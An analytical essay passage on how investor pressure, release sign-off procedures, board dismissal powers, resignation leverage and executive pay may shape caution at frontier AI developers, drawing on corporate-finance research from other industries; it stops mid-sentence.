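In 2023 Google was hurrying to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, when an advertisement showed the chatbot making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been punishing Google for carelessness, but Microsoft had presented its new AI search engine the day before, and many investors were also afraid that Google had fallen behind. Google's managers could reasonably have concluded that they should check their demonstrations, or that they should catch up faster. They released Bard to the public six weeks later.

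Investors accepted enormous spending at Alphabet and Meta when revenue was growing quickly enough to justify it, but they sold Microsoft's shares when growth slowed a little. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in January 2026 that the cloud business would have grown faster if it had received all the new AI chips. Microsoft had kept some of them for its own products and research, so investors were objecting, in part, to the company reserving computing power that teams like Suleyman's need.

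Strong results haven't always satisfied investors. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue rose 18%, its operating profit rose 21%, and revenue from Azure, its cloud computing service, rose 41%. But Microsoft's shares lagged far behind the wider market.

Investors' priorities also change over time. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how investors can shift their attention between a company's growth and its profit margins, and how managers follow. Pressure for growth gives AI developers a reason to release models sooner. If investors want margins instead, developers have a reason to build fewer data centres, which could slow the AI race, but they might also cut safety staff.

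The effect of investors' objections to spending also depends on timing. Before a company builds a data centre, worried investors may persuade it to build less and so train smaller models. Once the building and chips are in place, the same investors want revenue from them. A $100 billion data centre programme depreciated evenly over five years reduces profit by $5 billion a quarter, whether or not the company releases a model. Microsoft already faces such costs. In the segment that includes Azure, its cost of revenue rose 44% in fiscal 2026, while segment revenue rose 30%. Pichai and Nadella could probably have slowed down more easily before they committed to this spending than they can now.

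### The advantage of a rich parent

Salaried leaders arguably face less financial pressure than founders. Google earns most of its money from advertising and Microsoft from cloud services and office software, so neither company needs income from Gemini or Copilot to cover this year's costs. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Axios. Microsoft's operating profit in fiscal 2026 was $155 billion, so a $14 billion loss would have reduced it by less than 10%.

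Founders of private laboratories had no quarterly forecasts to meet, but they had to keep persuading investors to put in more money. Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June. A laboratory that delayed its best model just before a funding round would have had to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. In Stein's model, a company that expects to issue stock behaves like a manager who expects to sell it.

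Stein also gave a reason why a rich parent company might not help a young research unit. Investors in a mature company treat current profit as a good guide to the future, so its managers are under more pressure to keep profit up, and they may take money from the unit to do so. The unit might have been safer on its own, because nobody would expect it to make a profit yet.

Stein described Analog Devices, a chip maker that invested in small technology companies in the 1980s. Those companies' losses didn't appear in Analog's profits until accounting rules changed in 1985. Over the next three years, the losses used up an average of 18% of profit. Analog's investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. It kept increasing its own research budget, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the cut. Analog is one small company, and Stein offered it only as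 a suggestive case.

Google's conduct supports both sides. It funded years of DeepMind's scientific research that brought in little revenue, which fits Hassabis's remark at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure. But AI wasn't yet central to Google's profits when it provided most of that money. Investors now follow Gemini closely, and by August Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind a June target. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% when Hassabis changed posts that month.

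Nolan reported that Jeff Dean left Google on the same day, after 27 years there. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Dean thinks a company outside the stock market is freer to put other things before profit, and his view deserves some weight because he knew Google from the inside.

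But Discovery Loop isn't independent of listed companies, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its computing power. Discovery Loop plans to automate research in several fields, including machine learning, which is the kind of work Suleyman has warned about. Without shareholders to answer to, Dean could pause that work at a loss, but he could also continue it when shareholders might have preferred a safer business.

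### What voting control protects

SpaceX and Anthropic now have to publish quarterly results too. Musk's votes protect him from being dismissed by disappointed shareholders, and the trust and the founders' vote give Amodei considerable protection, but neither man can stop investors from selling their shares.

Zuckerberg's record at Meta shows how far voting control can protect a founder. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by almost a quarter in a day after investors objected to his spending on virtual reality. No shareholder vote could have forced him to change course, but two weeks later he cut 11,000 jobs, and he went on to call 2023 a "year of efficiency". When the shares fell 11% in October 2025 over his AI spending, he announced a much larger budget three months later. He can resist investors when he cares enough about a project, but after the 2025 fall he used that freedom to speed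 up AI development.

A low share price also makes new capital more expensive. At $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares to raise $10 billion. If the price fell by a quarter, it would need to issue about 161 million. The founders would keep 50.1% of the general votes either way, but existing shareholders' economic stakes would shrink. Musk can issue ordinary shares without losing control of SpaceX, but at a lower price he would have to sell more of the company to buy the same number of chips.

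A fall in the share price affects employees differently depending on when they joined. Anthropic's early staff have options to buy shares at very low prices, so they would still be rich if the share price halved. Someone who joined after the listing and was granted stock at the market price would lose half of its value. A costly delay might therefore harm Amodei's recruitment more than the loyalty of his longest-serving colleagues, who are also more likely to have joined because of safety.

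Anthropic's young business may ease the pressure on him at first. In Stein's model, investors give current profit less weight when it is a poor guide to future profit. A money manager joked to Stein about technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors may still worry about Anthropic's revenue growth, and releasing an AI model late can reduce that growth immediately.

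### Profiting from a rival

Alphabet competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Its stake was roughly 14% before the listing, worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's June valuation, according to Nolan. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. If those milestones are commercial, they give Amodei another reason not to delay.

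A rival's success can therefore raise a company's reported profit. Amazon, another large investor in Anthropic, recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its holding in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because a funding round had raised Anthropic's value. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Alphabet's profit should move with their price. A 10% rise in the value of a $135 billion stake would add $13.5 billion to pre-tax profit, about a tenth of what Alphabet earned in 2025.

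Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI differently. It normally records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss, so a higher valuation doesn't automatically raise its earnings. In fiscal 2026 the investment added $5.0 billion to net income, or $0.67 a share, after reducing net income by $3.6 billion the year before. Most of the gain came from the reorganisation of OpenAI's ownership. Microsoft also publishes results that exclude OpenAI, in which net income grew 22% instead of 31%. Analysts can easily ignore the gain, so it probably does little to relieve the pressure quarterly forecasts put on Nadella.

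These stakes slightly reduce the rivalry between the companies. Suppose Pichai delays Gemini for extra tests, and Alphabet loses $10 billion in market value because customers move to Anthropic. If Anthropic's value rises by the same amount, Alphabet recovers about $1.4 billion through its Anthropic shares, whereas it recovers nothing if the customers go to OpenAI.

The stake also gives Alphabet a reason to oppose caution at Anthropic. If Amodei withheld a dangerous model and Anthropic's value fell by 20%, Alphabet would lose about $27 billion on paper. Alphabet ordinarily has no vote to cast against such a decision, although Anthropic depends on it for some of its capital. If both companies paused together, Alphabet would lose Gemini sales while its Anthropic shares also lost value.

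## Who can overrule or dismiss an AI leader

Investors can make a delay expensive, but they can't order a company to release a model, as executives and directors can. A leader's freedom to be careful therefore also depends on who approves a release and who could replace the leader.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information. A chief executive who must approve a model can't check for himself whether it would help someone grow a dangerous virus. If he knows only what the testers tell him, he will usually accept their recommendation, and the testers then have real authority even though he formally makes the decision.

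### Who signs off a model

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google can publicly release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework doesn't identify that function, though a February 2025 version gave examples, including a safety council inside DeepMind. The most likely candidate now is DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

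The forum belongs to the laboratory that Koray Kavukcuoglu runs, and he reports to Sundar Pichai. If the forum blocks a Gemini model, Kavukcuoglu can presumably appeal to Pichai, since Google mentions procedures for escalating disputes. The framework does not require Pichai or Alphabet's directors to review a model that the forum approves. Some of those directors sit with senior managers on Google's AGI Futures Council, which only gives advice. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section "thin" and criticised Google's reliance on its own judgement.

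Google also gives the forum wide discretion in that judgement. When reviewers decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, they may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with few protections. If rivals do, a Gemini release can be easier to approve because it would add little further danger.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more specific and gives the final decision to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)." They receive a recommendation and the test results from before and after engineers added protections. The recommendation must include an argument that the model's risk is now low or medium and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough.

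If Microsoft means "executive officers" in the legal sense, Mustafa Suleyman can't approve his own division's models as one, because he isn't on Microsoft's list of them. That would usefully separate building a model from judging it. But an executive officer's delegate could be anyone, including Suleyman. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists Natasha Crampton as chief responsible AI officer, and she reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Satya Nadella is senior to everyone in this chain except the board.

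The chief executive's role is clearer at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2025. Under that Anthropic policy, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and protections, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic with the chief executive, became the officer in 2024, so both decision-makers were founders. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the division of duties may have changed.

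At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse that decision. Since September 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has had the power to delay a release. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep the committee under the nonprofit.

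| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers | Probably DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Kavukcuoglu, Pichai or Alphabet's board |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Nadella or Microsoft's board |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write the test reports | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's board |
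| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Altman or his delegate | OpenAI's board |

OpenAI wrote the board's right to reverse decisions into its framework. The other entries in the last column mostly follow from the ordinary powers of superiors and directors. For example, Pichai could stop a model that the forum had approved or release one that it had blocked.

However, overruling the experts can weaken later safety reviews, even if the wording of the framework stays the same. In Aghion and Tirole's model, employees put less effort into finding things out when they expect the boss to step in. If Pichai set aside three warnings in one year, DeepMind's testers would have less reason to spend a month looking for a fourth danger.

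### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to prevent Google from making the most important decisions. Before selling the company in 2014, they got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to agree to create an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's *1843* magazine in 2019 that this agreement gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

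The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, because Elon Musk was a member. Four months later Musk helped launch OpenAI as a competitor. The board never became a working institution, and Google never published a list of its members.

The founders then looked for protection in company law. Google was reorganising itself under Alphabet in 2015, and one idea was to make DeepMind a separate Alphabet company, as Waymo later became. A more ambitious plan was a "global interest company", which would have a public purpose and outsiders among its overseers. They also considered a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. It has no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it or collect its profits as dividends.

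In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks on DeepMind's independence were over, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* the following month. According to Olson, the founders had argued that no single corporation should control such a powerful technology, but the proposal made little financial sense for Alphabet after all it had invested. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent had written off a debt of £1.1 billion. DeepMind got a new ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, instead of independence.

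In 2014 DeepMind's founders could have refused to sell to Google, and they had another bidder. By 2021 Google owned the company, paid its bills and supplied its computers. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not have taken DeepMind's code or most of its research with them. A founder who wants a veto over future models after a sale would be wise to get it before selling, in a form that someone outside the company can enforce. Anthropic's trust has that kind of protection because its share carries a legal right to elect directors.

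Google let the founders pursue science for years with little commercial return, though it had no legal duty to do so. But it could also withdraw that freedom, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory to build Gemini. The restriction on military work did not last either. Google published a general pledge not to develop AI weapons in 2018 and dropped it in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI, so he may have changed his mind rather than been overruled.

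Independence might not have made DeepMind safer, since it would still have had to raise billions of dollars from investors who wanted rapid progress.

### Hassabis gives up daily control

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news. They closed 4% down, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026).

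Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. According to ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), he wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Pichai described him as "stepping up" and said Hassabis would stay closely connected to the laboratory.

The press put more weight on Google's problems. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported from interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development that Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it trailed rivals in internal tests of areas such as coding. There is no sign that anyone held the model back as too dangerous. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper had already left for competitors. 鲍, in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting,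 added that Google executives were increasingly unhappy with how little attention Hassabis paid to making money. One complaint was that he gave AlphaFold away. A person close to Google denied that there was any tension and pointed out that Hassabis had overseen Gemini's first release.

Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, gives two competing readings of the move, but both could be true. Hassabis had passed much of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after 2023, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, according to Cai. If Hassabis disliked running a product race, he could have been glad to hand it over to Kavukcuoglu, even if his superiors also preferred Kavukcuoglu for the job. Nothing published shows that Pichai dismissed Hassabis.

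The reorganisation reduced DeepMind's autonomy. Cai reported that several non-technical teams were moving into Google's corporate structure, and that leaders of the cloud business expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce AI chips. If he shares more chips with the cloud business, DeepMind will have fewer for long safety investigations as well as for training.

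Sergey Brin may matter more to Kavukcuoglu than the Launch Review forum. Brin has no executive title, but he backed Kavukcuoglu, and in April he urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. One of Cai's sources said that Brin also used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. He influences which models Google builds long before anyone has to approve a release. Pichai can't easily tell him to stop, because Brin and Larry Page can together outvote Alphabet's other shareholders.

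### Suleyman's changes of post

Suleyman lost much of his authority at DeepMind while it was still in talks over its independence. He went on leave in August 2019, which DeepMind described as a break after a hectic decade. That December he announced a move to Google to work on AI products and policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2021 that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties after employees complained that he bullied them, and that it had hired an outside lawyer to investigate. Suleyman apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard.

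So being a co-founder didn't protect him once Google owned the company. In this case, this was good for his staff, because they had somewhere to take their complaints. If a founder holds a majority of the votes, employees may have nobody above the founder to appeal to.

Suleyman's role at Microsoft changed in March 2026, when Jacob Andreou took over the Copilot assistant. Nadella and Suleyman told staff that they had been working on the plan for some time. Suleyman kept a place on Copilot's leadership team, and Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to him. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) connected the change to Microsoft's rush to improve Copilot and attract more users. Fortune (2026) took it as a sign that Microsoft was becoming more serious about building its own models.

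His remit is narrower, but whether he lost power depends on the decision. He now has more time for the models, where most of the dangerous capabilities would first appear, and less say over the customer products that use them. If he refused to finish a model for safety reasons, Andreou could still improve Copilot with one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The four directors who made the decision were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They had the legal right to dismiss him. The board belonged to a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and Altman had no shares with which to outvote it.

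Altman was back within five days. Nadella, whose company had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote on the board, but he offered jobs to Altman and any colleague who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors gave in rather than lose nearly all the staff, and all but D'Angelo left the board.

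Employees and Microsoft held the real authority over Altman, despite the board's formal authority. In explaining itself, the board also gave staff no specific example of dishonesty, so they had little reason to side with directors whom many of them barely knew.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be true if the directors had lost confidence in what he told them without objecting to any particular model.

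The episode also blurs the contrast between salaried leaders and founders. Nadella, an employee of a listed company, helped reinstate a founder whom a nonprofit board had dismissed. He had good commercial reasons, since Microsoft's products relied on OpenAI's models. But he could do it only because OpenAI's staff could leave and keep their careers, and perhaps their pay.

### Founders with and without a majority

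Musk and Mark Zuckerberg don't need this kind of support, because each can outvote the other shareholders. Directors can advise them, ask for reports or resign. If a safety committee at Meta or xAI blocked a model, it would rely on Zuckerberg or Musk to respect its decision.

Regulators and courts can still intervene. In 2018 Musk agreed to give up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years to settle accusations by the US financial regulator that he had misled investors on Twitter, though he stayed on as chief executive. The regulator was enforcing a clear law to protect shareholders. No American agency has a comparable power to remove a chief executive for releasing a dangerous AI model.

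Dario Amodei is easier to dismiss because the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. If the trustees thought he was ignoring a serious danger, they could elect directors willing to replace him.

But the trustees would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board in 2023. Amodei's co-founders might side with him, and so might long-serving employees, who own a great deal of stock. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, a legal power that OpenAI's staff did not have over its nonprofit. The trustees would therefore need evidence that persuaded Anthropic's own researchers. That would be hard, though perhaps less so at a company that many people joined because they were worried about AI.

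### A check on recklessness and a threat to caution

The power to dismiss a leader protects the public only if those who hold it notice recklessness and care about it. A board that judges by results may do neither. Suppose each rushed release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. A chief executive who rushes ten releases has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident and looking successful, while a careful one who delays all ten will miss every deadline. Directors who look only at outcomes would keep most of the reckless leaders and become impatient with the careful one.

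Directors could do much better by examining how the company made its decisions, including whether the testers had enough time and whether an executive overruled them. They don't need to wait for an accident to dismiss someone who hides a bad test result. But a leader controls much of the information that reaches the board, and OpenAI's directors found it hard to act on their suspicions when they couldn't explain them to others.

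The risk that a careful leader will be dismissed is also easy to exaggerate. Pichai has led Google since 2015, and he kept his job after the company fell behind ChatGPT and again after Gemini fell behind in 2026. Alphabet's directors seem willing to forgive a late model. They might be less forgiving if he refused to sell a finished one, but that has not happened.

The threat of dismissal probably discourages caution more than recklessness at Alphabet and Microsoft. Shareholders choose the directors, and a missed launch hurts financial results long before a hidden danger does. That doesn't make a founder with a voting majority safer, since nobody could dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk for ignoring a warning. The best arrangement would be a board that can dismiss the leader and has no financial reason to want a faster release. Anthropic and OpenAI have the formal structures closest to this.

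### Resignation as leverage

A division head can't dismiss the chief executive but can threaten to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by staying and complaining. The possibility of leaving makes a complaint more powerful, but if the most critical people go, the organisation loses those most likely to complain.

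A company that cares only about money will give in to a threat of resignation if

q × L > C

where q is the chance that the person will really leave, L is what the company would lose by it, and C is the cost of giving in. For example, Kavukcuoglu demands a three-month delay that would cost Google $3 billion, and Pichai thinks there is a 50% chance that he means it. If Google would lose $2 billion by his departure, the expected loss is only $1 billion, and Pichai refuses. If 50 senior researchers would follow him and the loss would be $8 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion, and Pichai agrees to wait.

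Google's employees won a dispute of this kind in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at first, though it might have grown, so Google had less to lose by giving it up than by losing scarce engineers. Delaying a flagship model would cost the company far more than giving up Maven did.

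A leader's threat to leave is weak if a willing successor is ready, or if he would forfeit so much stock that the company can guess he'd rather stay. Google has recently lost so many senior people that another departure would be unusually damaging, which strengthens Kavukcuoglu's position. Suleyman's position is weaker because Microsoft can use other companies' models and already employs Ali Farhadi, an experienced AI research leader who could take over.

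Leaders who threaten to quit lose that leverage once they leave. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic. They could then run a laboratory their own way, but they lost their influence over OpenAI, which went on to release ChatGPT. By founding a strong competitor, they also gave OpenAI another reason to hurry.

A resignation can still have an effect if the person explains it publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI broke up his team, but 11 days after his statement its board created the committee that can now delay releases. The board may already have been planning the committee, so it is uncertain whether Leike influenced the decision.

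Companies can also use employees' shares to discourage them from speaking out. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year because he doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, expecting to lose stock that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed by it. Such agreements deprive directors of the testimony they would need to tell a reckless leader from a successful one.

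## Stock pay, founder status and safety in other industries

Nine AI leaders are too few to show statistically whether pay or ownership affects safety. Food makers, drug companies, banks and mines allow better comparisons because there are more of them and researchers have counted their recalls, losses and injuries.

### Why an option rewards a gamble

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the share price rises above the strike, the holder can buy at the strike price and gain the difference. If the share price is below the strike when the option expires, the option is worthless no matter how far the price has fallen, whereas a shareholder loses more with every dollar of decline.

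Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and its chief executive could launch a product early by skipping some safety tests. If she does, the price is equally likely to rise to $130 or to fall to $60 because the product fails. The average is $95, so shareholders should want her to run the tests.

| What she holds | Value if she runs the tests | If the gamble succeeds | If it fails | Average gain or loss from gambling |
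|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $130 | $60 | −$5 |
| One option, strike price $100 | $0 | $30 | $0 | +$15 |
| One option, strike price $3 | $97 | $127 | $57 | −$5 |
| Performance stock, on course for one share | $100 | $260 | $0 | +$30 |
| Performance stock, on course for the maximum of two shares | $200 | $260 | $0 | −$70 |

The performance stock in this example pays two shares after a success and none after a failure.

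Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei hold mostly ordinary shares, so a gamble like this would cost them money on average. Musk's unearned performance shares are closer to a gamble, because he gets none if SpaceX doesn't meet the conditions, but he has few options compared with the shares he owns outright. Anthropic employees' options have an average strike price of about $3, which is so low that they behave almost exactly like shares.

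Alphabet and Microsoft pay Pichai and Nadella in stock rather than options, but performance stock can also reward risk-taking. An executive on course for the target number of shares gains from taking the risk, because success brings both more shares and a higher share price. An executive already on course for the maximum has much more to lose. The same contract can therefore encourage risk in a mediocre year and discourage it in a good one. The example exaggerates this effect, because a single launch would seldom move a payout from nothing to double.

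Pichai's Waymo and Wing units are closer to options, but they reward risks with cars and drones, not with Gemini.

### Recalls of food and medicine

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether stock options make chief executives less careful. They followed 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. They calculated how much of each executive's pay over two years came as options, then checked for product recalls in the following year. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, reports that they looked at two classes of recall, one for products that could kill or seriously harm somebody and one for products that might cause temporary or reversible illness.

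Companies that gave their CEOs a larger share of their pay in options had more recalls. Chandler (2016), in *Stock options*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall. For example, a 10% chance would rise to about 13.5%.

The recalls can't have caused the pay, because the researchers measured pay first. But a board may give more options to an executive it wants to launch new kinds of products, and those products might lead to more recalls however the executive is paid. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, since a company can avoid a recall by hiding a defect.

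Options had little effect on founders. Adam Wowak told Gilroy (2015), in the university's own *Throwing caution to the wind*, that founders were "more or less immune". This fits the idea that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout, but a simpler explanation is that they usually own a lot of shares. Suppose two chief executives each have 100,000 options with a strike price of $100, and one is a founder who also owns a million shares. On average, the gamble in the table earns the non-founder $1.5 million. The founder gains the same amount on her options but loses $5 million on her shares, so she would turn it down even if she had no special attachment to the company.

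The recall study didn't examine restricted stock, which many companies now use instead of options. Wowak thought restricted stock should give executives a more balanced view of risk, because they lose money when the share price falls. But *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, by Bouwmeester and Matthaei, is less encouraging about equity pay in general. Over 25 years, US companies that relied more on equity to pay executives had more regulatory violations, while those with higher fixed pay for their size had fewer. These are correlations, and fast-growing companies may both pay in equity and break more rules.

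### Bank chiefs who lost money with their shareholders

Many reformers want executives to own more stock so that they share in any losses. Bank chief executives already owned a lot of stock in their banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) studied 95 US banks and found that, at the end of 2006, the median chief executive held stock and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay.

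Large stakes held by chief executives did not protect banks in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars each chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. When that gain was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks), the bank's stock return during the crisis was 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned predicted its stock return less well than the dollar value of the stake.

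The chiefs apparently didn't see the crisis coming. More than three quarters of them reported no share sales, and they lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggested that the chiefs took risks they thought were good for shareholders and for themselves. A leader who owns a stake in the company has a reason to avoid known dangers but can still underestimate others.

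This explanation leaves out the money that bankers made before the crisis. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both banks collapsed, but their leaders had already been able to spend that money or invest it elsewhere. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the view, opposed to Fahlenbrach and Stulz's, that pay led executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Pichai and Nadella have sold stock regularly, as those bankers did, while most of Amodei's stock is still locked up.

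All 95 banks also went through the same crisis. Chief executives with large stakes may have favoured the investments that happened to fail in 2008, and a different crisis could have hurt other banks.

A bank's shares are somewhat like options because the bank borrows so much. The average bank in the sample had only about $7 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets. If those assets lost $20 in value, shareholders would lose only their $7, and lenders, the deposit insurer or taxpayers would bear the other $13. The US government's rescue programme gave money to 54 of the 98 banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz started with.

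### Founders spend more

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, compared founders with other chief executives at 2,327 large listed US companies from 1992 to 2002. Founders ran 361 of the companies for at least part of that time. Founders spent more on research and on buildings and equipment than the other chief executives. They also spent more than their successors at the same company, by about 22% on research and 38% on buildings and equipment, although the 38% figure is less certain.

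An investor who had put equal amounts into the founder-led companies would have earned 8.3% a year more than the usual risk factors predicted. The advantage was still 4.4% after Fahlenbrach allowed for the chief executive's shareholding, time in office and many other differences. Something about founders besides their shareholdings therefore seems to matter, perhaps their character or job security.

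A company's success can also affect whether its founder stays. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, found that good performance made a founder less likely to remain CEO. Fahlenbrach tried to account for this by using facts that predict whether a founder is still in charge but shouldn't affect current spending, such as whether the company carried the founder's name when it went public. Other researchers disagree about the benefits, and *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) lists several who found that founders harm performance.

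Research and data centres largely determine how fast AI advances, although none of this evidence measures safety. Meta's spending plan for 2026 was smaller than Alphabet's in dollars but larger relative to 2025 revenue, at roughly 60% against about 45%. This fits Fahlenbrach's result, but two companies are weak evidence, and Alphabet's founders still control Alphabet.

Founders have a mixed record on obeying rules. Some evidence suggests that, among large US companies between 2009 and 2018, founder-led ones committed fewer environmental violations. But *Patrolling the Securities Laws* reports that while shareholders are less likely to sue founder-led companies, the US financial regulator is 18% more likely to investigate them than the average company. It attributes the higher rate of investigation mainly to founders' personal traits, including power and overconfidence. An investigation doesn't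 prove misconduct, and regulators may look more closely at famous people.

### Owners whose votes exceed their stakes

Musk and Zuckerberg hold a much larger percentage of the votes than of the shares. *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Forst, Chavez and colleagues, 2021) examined this gap at companies with dual-class shares. It found that companies' social performance was worse the more insiders' control exceeded their economic stake, chiefly in the treatment of employees and local communities. Social responsibility scores often reflect a company's policies and publicity as well as its conduct, so this is weaker evidence than injury counts.

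Special voting rights may also protect leaders less than expected. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a recent survey with new data on US listings, found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer than others. But many chief executives leave by choice, and an average is weak evidence about someone who holds 82% of the votes.

Controlling owners' preferences have a limited effect on how much their companies pollute. In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2024) examined 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States, using the companies' reported emissions for 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to search for evidence that a controlling family cared about the environment, such as donations, campaigning or green investments outside the company.

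Companies whose controlling families showed little concern emitted about 25% more carbon than similar companies with no controlling owner, while those with concerned families emitted about the same. In countries and industries where cutting emissions was probably cheap, companies with concerned families emitted 10% to 24% less than companies with no controlling owner. Where it was probably expensive, family companies emitted 20% to 50% more, whatever the family's views. The language model could find only public acts, so some families counted as concerned may only have had good publicity.

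Carbon emissions are like a dangerous AI model in that people outside the company bear most of the harm. If the same pattern held for AI, a founder's concern about it would matter most when a precaution cost little, and would not reliably predict whether he would accept a delay that cost billions.

Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025), in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, explain mathematically why a large owner might resist such a cost. Suppose a precaution costs the company c and is worth b to every person in a population of N. Society should want it if

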